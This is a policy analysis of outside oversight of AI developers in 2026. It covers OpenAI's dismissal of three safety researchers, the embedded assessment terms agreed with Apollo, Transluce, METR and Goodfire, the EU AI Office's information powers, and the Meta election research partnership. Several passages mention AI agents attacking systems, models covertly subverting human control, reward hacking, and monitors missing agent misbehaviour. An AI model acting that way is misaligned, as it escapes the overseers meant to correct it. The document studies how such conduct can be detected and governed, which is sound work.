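Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

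Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

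OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the breach of trust was serious and went beyond what the researchers described. The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in a letter from the three, which urged it to keep working with outside researchers.

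Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. OpenAI has not described the additional breach, and the accounts of what it told the researchers come from the researchers themselves. But their contact with an outside evaluator was at least part of the dispute. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that OpenAI had dismissed the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with a safety organisation, according to the Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees now have a reason to say less to evaluators. METR would then have fewer findings to publish, even if it softened none of them, because employees would be less likely to tell it where to look.

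Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but so far it has not. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, in which a METR employee and a Redwood researcher found several new weaknesses. METR was also among the four assessors OpenAI named the following month. METR declined to comment when NPR asked about the dismissals. It may have been protecting its access, but it may also have lacked the facts or owed OpenAI confidentiality.

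### The four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire on 16 November. Their first assessments concern models during training and internal use.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that it has not occurred in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) similarly describes outside assessments as a way to confirm claims about safety or add evidence to them. Agreeing the claims in advance makes the results easier to check, but it leaves less room to find a problem that neither OpenAI nor Apollo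 had thought of.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest people. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information that is technically difficult to provide, poses a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

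Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but again not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, a useful safeguard that Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo's announcement. The restriction on employee information protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also means that an employee's warning may reach the public only as a statement that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

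Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot. In early December, Apollo said publicly that OpenAI had limited its access. Researchers at Nightingale, another safety group, said the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If they do, the public will at least know from Apollo's disclosure not to treat an inconclusive result as a clean one.

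Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model games the measure of success without doing the task). Its six weeks on site were due to begin in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff members and provides equipment and computing power, but does not pay Transluce. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will publish those requests and any that OpenAI refused.

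Transluce decides what its report concludes. OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can tell readers if the removals meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the company's overseers may read a damaging result that the public does not. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

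METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed limits and study a sample of the run's records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader scope. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents like the Hugging Face attack. The two have preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled the assessment's scope.

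Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Goodfire's work may make models safer, but it provides less outside scrutiny than the work of an assessor that reports mainly to the public.

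Korbak said the programme showed OpenAI quietly retreating from an "awkward overpromise". Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The first reply is fair, but Altman himself had set a standard in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

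All four projects are mainly about human oversight. Transluce comes closest to studying how AI influences people, because it will examine OpenAI's tests for manipulation. None of the assessors has announced a study of whether ordinary users come to rely on ChatGPT or change their beliefs because of it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded assessors monitor how the public uses a model, and note that a model may influence people in systematic ways that are hard to detect in individual conversations. Embedded assessors could study conversation logs that would be hard to share outside the company, so the lack of such a project reflects a choice of subject more than a technical barrier.

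### How the terms compare with proposed standards

The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its assessment. This makes the terms easier to compare, but an evaluator can disclose its conditions without meeting the standard. Charnock and colleagues, citing the Forum, say evaluators should at least control the content of their reports, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer or payments that depend on the result.

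By that measure, the May report and the Transluce agreement do well on control of the text, and Transluce also does well on payment. METR's June evaluation falls short because OpenAI had to approve it. Any report that Anthropic could block because the evaluator was new would fall short too.

| Assessment | Could the developer block the text? | What could it remove? | What can readers learn about removals? |
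|---|---|---|---|
| METR on four companies, May 2026 | No, but a company could leave silently before releasing information | Its own non-public information | Only those METR considered highly relevant |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Yes | Anything, by withholding approval | That OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Not because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information, including evidence | How removals affect the conclusions |
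| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Only results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether removals meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research centre GovAI, ask for considerably more, including continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and the same access as employees who do similar work. A developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing to share information. It could redact only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive material, and the evaluator would say whether each redaction mattered. The developer would then publish its response to the recommendations.

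OpenAI's pilots of six weeks and four months are far from continuous. OpenAI also has a broad right to remove "other non-public information" from Transluce's report, since almost everything an embedded assessor sees is non-public. The ban on publishing about internal-only models is a bigger departure, because Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded assessment is especially useful for these models, which tests tied to a public release may never cover.

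They recommend against letting developers block publication at all, but they also discuss a clause that would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learns that an assessment took place, along with its purpose and dates. This clause would be better for readers than the silent exit in METR's pilot, because readers would know there was a result they had not seen.

OpenAI has adopted some of the other safeguards. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on dispute resolution, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods typically make an assessor wait before taking a job with the developer, which reduces the temptation to please a future employer.

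### A finding that rests on a trade secret

Redaction can begin to work like editorial control. Suppose an embedded assessor finds that a chatbot agrees with users' false beliefs in 30% of test conversations, up from 10% before the developer began training it with a reward for each time a user came back within two days. Competitors don't know about this reward, and the developer considers it a trade secret.

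The assessor's draft states that rewarding the model when users came back raised how often it agreed with false beliefs from 10% to 30%. The developer asks the assessor to remove the mention of the reward, so the sentence now attributes the increase to "a change in training". Customers still learn that the product became worse, and rivals learn nothing useful. But a regulator no longer learns which practice to look for at other companies.

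The developer then points out that the 10% figure is also non-public, because it comes from a version the developer never released. Without that figure, all that remains in the report is that the chatbot agrees with false beliefs in 30% of test conversations. Each request concerned information that really was confidential, and the developer never asked the assessor to change its opinion. But the report no longer includes the finding that the developer's own decision had tripled the problem, and now describes only a flaw that any chatbot might have. Under terms like Transluce's, the developer wouldn't even need to make the second request, because the assessor couldn't publish a result about an internal-only version.

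A note about a redaction can restore some of the missing information. If the assessor writes that the developer removed the evidence for a conclusion about what caused a problem, readers learn that the assessor identified a cause and that the developer knows what it is. A legislator could then ask the developer about it. A general statement that the report omits confidential information would be much less useful, because the same statement could appear on a report with nothing damaging removed. The note also depends on what the assessor thinks matters, and METR's high bar for challenging redactions shows how an assessor's relationship with the developer can affect that judgment.

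An assessor that thinks the redaction goes too far can object. Transluce can take such a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but the committee belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI. The contract could instead name an outside arbitrator who is bound to secrecy and can read the full draft. The arbitrator would ask what a competitor could learn from the disputed sentence, and whether different wording could protect the secret without losing the finding. A reasonable compromise would be to say that the developer had rewarded the model for bringing users back, but leave out the two-day rule. The report could also state that the problem had become three times as common, without describing the unreleased version.

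Arbitration would need a short deadline, or the developer could use the dispute to delay the report until it had replaced the model. Even if the developer accepted the ruling, it could choose another assessor the following year, so an assessor that wanted to be invited back might never seek arbitration. A law requiring annual audits would guarantee another audit, but not that the developer would hire the same auditor.

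## The European AI Office: powers to demand information from developers

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and power products such as ChatGPT. It has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against the developers of these models since 2 August 2026. A developer can legally refuse METR or Apollo Research access to its models, but if it refuses the AI Office, it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

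The AI Office can therefore criticise a developer and still have a legal right to examine its next model. But the Act does far more to get information to the AI Office than to the public. By the end of November the Commission had sent developers two rounds of questions and had apparently published no findings about any model.

### From a letter to a fine

If the AI Office suspects that a developer monitors its agents badly, it can start with an informal "structured dialogue" or go straight to a formal request. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask for the documents that developers must keep and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer's lawyers may reply, but the developer remains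 responsible for what they write.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also test one of the most advanced models to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) keeps the draft rule on weights and employee-level access, and also covers the infrastructure that runs the model. The Commission can specify how quickly the model must respond during the tests. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, so the developer can't learn the test questions from the logs and train its model on them.

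Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer reduce a systemic risk if the tests raise serious and substantiated concerns about it. The Commission can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer may instead offer commitments during a dialogue. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action, so a case can end without a fine.

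Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages. The developer can also ask to see the Commission's file. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing to provide access or information even if the model turns out to be safe. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

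The procedure is slow, but if a developer appears to have broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These measures, which AISI has no power to order, can include keeping a model off the European market.

A fine can't force a company to hand over its weights, and a rich company might prefer to pay. The Commission can probably apply more pressure by threatening to cut the company off from European customers.

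### What the law says about telling the public

Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 do not require the Commission to publish a developer's answers, the results of its own tests or the fines it imposes. Article 101 requires the Commission to inform the AI Board of fines "as appropriate". The implementing regulation adds no duty to publish.

The duty of confidentiality is much clearer. Article 78, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires everyone involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. In particular, they must protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. Recital 167, in the European Commission's text, gives the aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation" among European and national authorities, and also mentions national security and the effective enforcement of the Act.

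These rules protect a developer's secrets, but an embarrassing conclusion is not necessarily a secret. If the AI Office found that a chatbot often agreed with users' false beliefs, the Commission could presumably publish that conclusion and leave out the confidential details. Publication is harder when the secret is part of the finding, as with the imaginary developer that rewarded its chatbot for bringing users back.

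The implementing regulation has a procedure for such disputes. The Commission can make a developer identify what it considers confidential, justify each claim, supply a redacted version and briefly describe each redaction. If the developer doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it gives the developer a week to object. It can then issue a reasoned decision and, at least a week later, disclose the information. The Commission therefore has the final say, subject to the courts, and could rule that the public should know about the reward. In contrast, each company in METR's May report decided which of its own secrets METR could reveal.

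But this procedure applies to information the Commission obtains for formal proceedings that could lead to a fine. If the AI Office tests a model and never opens proceedings, only the general duty of confidentiality applies, and the Commission does not have to tell the public that the test took place. An article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that developers' claims of trade secrecy could make the Act harder to enforce.

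*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) explains that, under the Act, more sensitive information goes to smaller audiences, which have to keep it confidential.

| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| A "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content | The public |
| Information needed to build products on the model | The companies that build them |
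| Technical documentation and answers to formal questions | The AI Office |
| Reports of serious incidents | The AI Office |
| Fines | The developer; the AI Board "as appropriate" |

The public is entitled to only one item in the table, which concerns the model's training data. It would help a novelist who suspects that a company trained its model on her books, but it wouldn't tell her whether the model manipulates its users or escapes its developer's control.

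### What developers have to report and who checks it

Much of what the AI Office knows comes from the developers' own reports. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Code is voluntary and sets out how a developer can comply with the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that does not sign can show compliance in another way. But signing has a benefit, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

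Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November that developers of very capable models must have outside experts test the models, must monitor them once they are on the market, and must report incidents to the AI Office, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

Under the requirement for outside testing, a developer could no longer turn every evaluator away, but this only partly solves the problem of voluntary access if the developer can still choose a lenient one. The Commission has at least tried to influence the quality of the work. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said the Commission sent developers guidance on how outsiders should carry out an evaluation, and that good evaluation requires expertise and enough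 time.

An open letter to EU leaders in November made a related criticism. Its signatories, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including those about computing power and test results. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised the letter. The AI Office already has the legal power to check, so the objection is mainly about its resources and willingness to use that power.

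### The first binding requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August. Virkkunen announced them on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain the difference.

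The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that companies need not answer a "simple" request about an AI system, such as an app, but can be fined if they answer and mislead the regulator. The August requests, however, concerned models. Under Article 91, a model's developer "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. The letters therefore seem to have been binding despite their title.

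On 1 September the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Virkkunen later said that about ten had received questions about safety and about 20 about copyright. Mondaq says the copyright questions alone went to more than 30 companies, which is hard to reconcile with her figures. It says those companies had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

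The safety questions covered protection against attacks, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Virkkunen told an interviewer that the Commission had not written to every developer because it had already held close talks with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This is a sensible use of limited staff. It also lets a cooperative developer avoid a formal request and the publicity that comes with it.

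Foo (2026) reported on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission privately about their agents' attacks before the public learned of them. Both companies nevertheless received requests for information, as did several Chinese companies, Virkkunen confirmed in October, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The AI Office had judged the documents that the two companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays a Euronews report. If that is right, the legal power was immediately useful, because it let the AI Office demand more than the companies had chosen to give.

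Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called these incidents the first test of the rules, but some lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to them at all, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The dispute matters because the Commission can demand only information that it needs to assess compliance with the Act. A developer could argue that an attack during an internal test, before the enforcement powers began, had nothing to do with a product on the European market. The Commission could reply that some duties start before a model is on the market, since a developer must notify the Commission when it learns that it is developing one of the most advanced models.

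All the companies replied to the first round of questions, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them, which had affected Europe and how the companies had changed their practices. Uuk says it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

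Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not seem to know what their agents were doing. A legal power to demand documents helps little when the developer doesn't have the information either. The AI Office would then have to run its own tests or inspect the developer's systems.

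Her remarks were unflattering to two companies whose cooperation the Commission was still seeking. In October she had also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, though she thought such warnings might be partly marketing. These public criticisms of developers' behavior are some evidence that the Commission is willing to offend them, but they are less specific than AISI's August report.

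### Why there are no published findings yet

Virkkunen said in November that the AI Office was still analysing the first replies. The accounts of its work published by early December mention no test of a model under Article 92, no formal proceedings and no fine. The open letter that month urged the Commission to go beyond requests for information and use its other powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

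The AI Office's three months of silence are weak evidence that it is reluctant to publish. AISI published its August report within nine days of its last test, but that report described what AISI had seen. The AI Office has to decide whether a company broke the law, and must let the company respond before it imposes a fine. An accusation that later failed in court would damage the AI Office and help the developer.

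The Commission's preference for informal talks could have a more lasting effect. It calls "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" and says they may intensify now that it has enforcement powers. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that the AI Office may turn to formal powers if the talks do not resolve its concerns, and that the EU's data protection board and its fundamental rights agency have called for strong enforcement. Suppose the AI Office learns in one of these talks that a developer's monitors miss a fifth of its agents' serious misbehaviour, and the developer fixes the problem. Customers still never learn that they relied on faulty monitoring, and nobody warns other developers with the same problem.

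Politics could also discourage publication. According to Uuk's summary, the Financial Times reported in November that the EU was renewing its efforts to reach a global agreement on AI, which would need American support. A harsh report about an American developer could make that support harder to win. No source shows that this concern has delayed publication, but CAISI's experience suggests that governments can have stronger reasons than developers to keep findings private.

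### Whether the AI Office will study human influence

The AI Office's published questions are mainly about human oversight, specifically whether developers can control their agents and monitor their models. Virkkunen said in October that the risks were currently concentrated in cybersecurity, and mentioned biological weapons and terrorism as possible future dangers. She did not mention persuasion or emotional reliance.

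The Act could cover those subjects. Article 91 applies to any information the Commission needs to assess compliance, which could include the conversation logs that outside researchers cannot demand. According to Mondaq, the AI Office also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own model, so it oversees a developer's chatbot as well as the underlying model. It also supervises AI systems inside the very large platforms that the Digital Services Act regulates.

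The European Commission would have to connect a demand for usage data to one of the developer's duties. The most obvious is the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which it describes as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. A chatbot that shifted the political opinions of millions of voters could fit that description. Severe emotional reliance in a small share of users would be harder to classify as a systemic risk, although for a popular chatbot that share can still be a very large number of people.

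The August questions about monitoring after release may already have produced some relevant evidence, if the Commission asked developers to look for effects on users and not only for misuse and technical failures. In November, members of the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes civil society groups and businesses, discussed two possible subjects for future advice, AI companions and AI agents. If the AI Office publishes nothing about emotional reliance in the next year, its priorities may explain that better than fear of developers.

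### Where the AI Office still needs goodwill

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to request information as the foundation of the AI Office's other powers, because the Office can't judge compliance without reliable information about the models. The Office can get this information more easily from people who want to help.

The AI Office also has limited expertise of its own. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The European Commission has invited bids for outside technical help, including with testing the safety and security of AI agents. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, according to Mätzler.

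When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible check on conflicts of interest, but many of the people best qualified to test advanced models work for organisations that have agreements with developers, such as METR and Apollo Research. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, though an evaluator that hopes to keep working with OpenAI may hesitate to test OpenAI's model for a regulator. If it accepts, it has to keep the sensitive information it receives confidential.

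The AI Office can get some information without the developer's help. Mätzler reports that the Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers, another for complaints and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. An employee who thinks a developer's answers are incomplete can now tell the Office, which can then ask more specific questions. This reduces the developer's advantage in knowing more than the Office does.

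In the earlier illustration, an expected loss of 1.8 outweighed a finding worth 1. If the law now guarantees access, but 30% of the value of that access still depends on voluntary help, such as candid explanations from engineers, the expected loss falls to 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.54 and the finding becomes worth publishing. The regulator would have a reason to keep quiet only if voluntary help supplied more than about 56% of the value. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a legal right can greatly reduce deterrence even when cooperation still matters.

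Developers also have leverage over Europe, because a company could respond to a harsh finding by releasing its next model there later or not at all. Doing so would lose the company European sales, so the threat is more credible for a model that only a few customers can use. Virkkunen wants to speed up the development of European models so that Europe does not depend on American and Chinese ones.

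### ENISA's long wait for Mythos

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to negotiate for access to Anthropic's Mythos models. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its new models. KFGO quoted Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, as saying that OpenAI was "proactively offering" access, while the exchanges with Anthropic were good but had not reached a stage where he could speculate about access.

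That month Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA to discuss the cyber risks of Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported this along with Regnier's warning that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos if it needed it.

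Agence Europe reported that Anthropic offered ENISA access to a Mythos model before those powers began. But the talks lasted months, and the US ban on foreign users in June may have caused some of the delay.

ENISA could not compel Anthropic, but Anthropic made its offer when the Commission was about to gain a legal right to demand access. The approaching deadline may have strengthened Europe's position, but the timing does not prove this, because Anthropic was also facing public pressure.

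The new powers would not necessarily have given ENISA what it wanted. Article 92 lets the Commission request access to assess compliance or investigate systemic risks. ENISA supports the Commission on cybersecurity and might help with such a test, but a cybersecurity agency may also want to use a model to find weaknesses in European networks before attackers do. Article 92 was not designed for that use, so ENISA might still have to negotiate for access.

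The Commission also has not shown that it can obtain a model that the US government wants to keep from foreigners. If it demanded Mythos 5.1 while the US government was telling Anthropic to withhold the model from them, Anthropic would have to choose between a European fine and a conflict with its own government. The fine could be large, but Anthropic cut off every Mythos 5 customer in response to Lutnick's order in June.

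## Social media: compulsory information requests and a voluntary research partnership

The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only a few months, so it is too early to tell from its record whether a legal right to information leads to published criticism. The European Commission has used similar powers over the largest social media platforms since 2023. In 2026 it publicly accused TikTok of a design that weakens people's control over how long they scroll, a finding about influence on people that is unwelcome to the company.

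An earlier project shows how much outsiders could learn with a company's permission. In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academics study how the two platforms affected people during the US presidential election.

### Who controlled the 2020 election study

Seventeen academics joined a team of Meta researchers. Natalie Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University assembled the academic group. The founders of Social Science One, which sets up partnerships between companies and academics, had recommended Stroud and Tucker to Meta. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts* describes the access as "no-strings-attached" and says the academics settled at the start that they would publish whatever they found without interference.

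The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who spent more than 500 hours in its meetings, interviewed 41 people and read emails and drafts. He published his conclusions in *Science* in 2023 as "Independence by Permission" and explained them in an interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023). He describes more conditions attached to the partnership than Annenberg's account does.

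Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. They hired their own public relations firm, which researchers at poorer universities could not have afforded. They had the final say on the design of the studies, the interpretation of the results and the wording of the papers. Meta could refuse anything that endangered users' privacy or broke its legal obligations. It also would not let the academics invent new features to see whether these made people less polarised or better informed, so they could only test changes such as switching off an account or reordering a feed.

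The academics never held the raw data on individual users. They could have got it by becoming temporary Meta employees, as other researchers have done, but they thought this would compromise them. Instead they checked the code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen.

### What the feed experiments found

In the best-known experiment, the researchers replaced the usual algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, participants spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political knowledge and hostility towards the other party did not measurably change.

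Another experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Removing them did not reduce polarisation either, and it left participants knowing less about politics, according to Wagner's summary in Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023).

These results are good evidence of what happens when one person's feed changes for three months, but much weaker evidence of what the algorithm has done to politics. The participants' friends, newspapers and politicians all kept using the ordinary Facebook, and people had been using it for years before the experiment began. Wagner also thought researchers were probably least likely to see polarisation fall during an election campaign. He said that ideally they would have started almost two years earlier.

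The feed experiment's results were a surprise, according to an article excerpted by Information for Practice, because researchers had spent almost a decade gathering evidence that Facebook disproportionately amplifies misinformation. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues began a dispute over the experiment with a letter to *Science*, which pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its feed around the election. They estimated that these changes had cut the share of misinformation in users' feeds by at least 24%.

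The comparison between the two groups is still valid despite this criticism, because both used the platforms during the same weeks. But readers can't assume that the algorithm tested in the experiment behaves like the one Meta normally uses. The ordinary feed might have shown people more content from untrustworthy sources than the emergency version did. Meta had an obvious reason to make the changes, and the letter is not evidence that it made them to improve the study's results. Even so, the company could alter the product during the experiment, and the academics could not stop it.

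### How Meta influenced the project without blocking a paper

Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, and he did not report that Meta had suppressed any finding. The company mostly kept its promises, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views*. Wagner still advised against using the project as a model.

One team wanted data on which users follow which others, but Meta said no. After *Science* accepted the paper, one of the academics mentioned that the data would have been nice to have, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have done it. Another team on the project was already using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether the conflicting answers came from a misunderstanding or a lack of candour. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question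 truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

That is some evidence against the idea that voluntary access makes companies candid in ways no law could. The two teams worked together for three years, and many of their members came to trust each other. Wagner saw Meta's researchers freely offer advice on methods. He noticed possible reticence only about what data existed, the one thing the academics could not find out any other way.

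Meta also influenced the order in which the papers appeared. Its researchers told Wagner they expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects and recommended finishing those first. There were good reasons for this order, since experiments are quicker to analyse and a leading journal is more likely to accept them. The academics agreed, and the first headlines suggested that Facebook had not ruined politics. A broader paper on the information people saw on Facebook had to wait, although its lead author was an assistant professor who needed it for tenure.

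The sharpest disagreement was over Meta's publicity. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence" that the platforms' key features "alone" cause harmful polarisation, as Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reported. Hardly anyone serious had claimed that social media was the only cause. *Science* objected to Clegg's interpretation, and Wagner agreed. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers, but held it back when Stroud and Tucker protested.

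A company that cannot edit a paper can still affect which data it uses, when it is published and how the public first hears about it. AI developers have much the same advantages. Kalkar and colleagues observe that developers largely control what evaluators test and how others interpret the results.

The study is a poor test of whether Meta would have tolerated unfavorable findings, because the first results mostly suited the company. The academics' right to publish was strongest in writing, and Meta had little reason to challenge it over these papers. Wagner expected some of the later papers to be less flattering to Meta.

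### What the Digital Services Act lets regulators demand

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess every year whether their services create "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, fundamental rights or users' health. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce any they find.

The Digital Services Act gives the European Commission separate powers to request information, conduct interviews and carry out inspections. The Commission can begin with a simple request, or issue a formal decision that obliges the company to answer. A company that supplies misleading information can be fined up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover. If it breaks the Act's main duties, the limit is 6%, twice the AI Act's maximum for developers of general-purpose models.

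A legal duty to assess risks gives a company a reason to look for them, which voluntary access does not. A large platform that never asks whether its app is addictive may already have broken the law, whereas nothing happens to an AI developer if an evaluator never asks whether its chatbot makes people dependent. The Commission can make its case by showing that the platform had signs of a problem and left them out of its assessment, without proving that the app harmed a particular person.

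### Article 40 and researchers' access to data

Researchers outside government also have rights under Article 40. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), published by the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers can apply directly to a platform for public data, such as posts anyone can read. For data that only the company holds, they need approval from a national regulator, which then makes the request for them. The second route opened fully in October 2025.

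Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether teenagers who scroll after midnight heed TikTok's reminders to stop. She applies through an online portal. The regulator checks that she works for a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses her funding, can keep personal data safe, and needs the data for research on a systemic risk in the EU. If she passes, the regulator in the country where the platform has its European base sends the company a "reasoned request".

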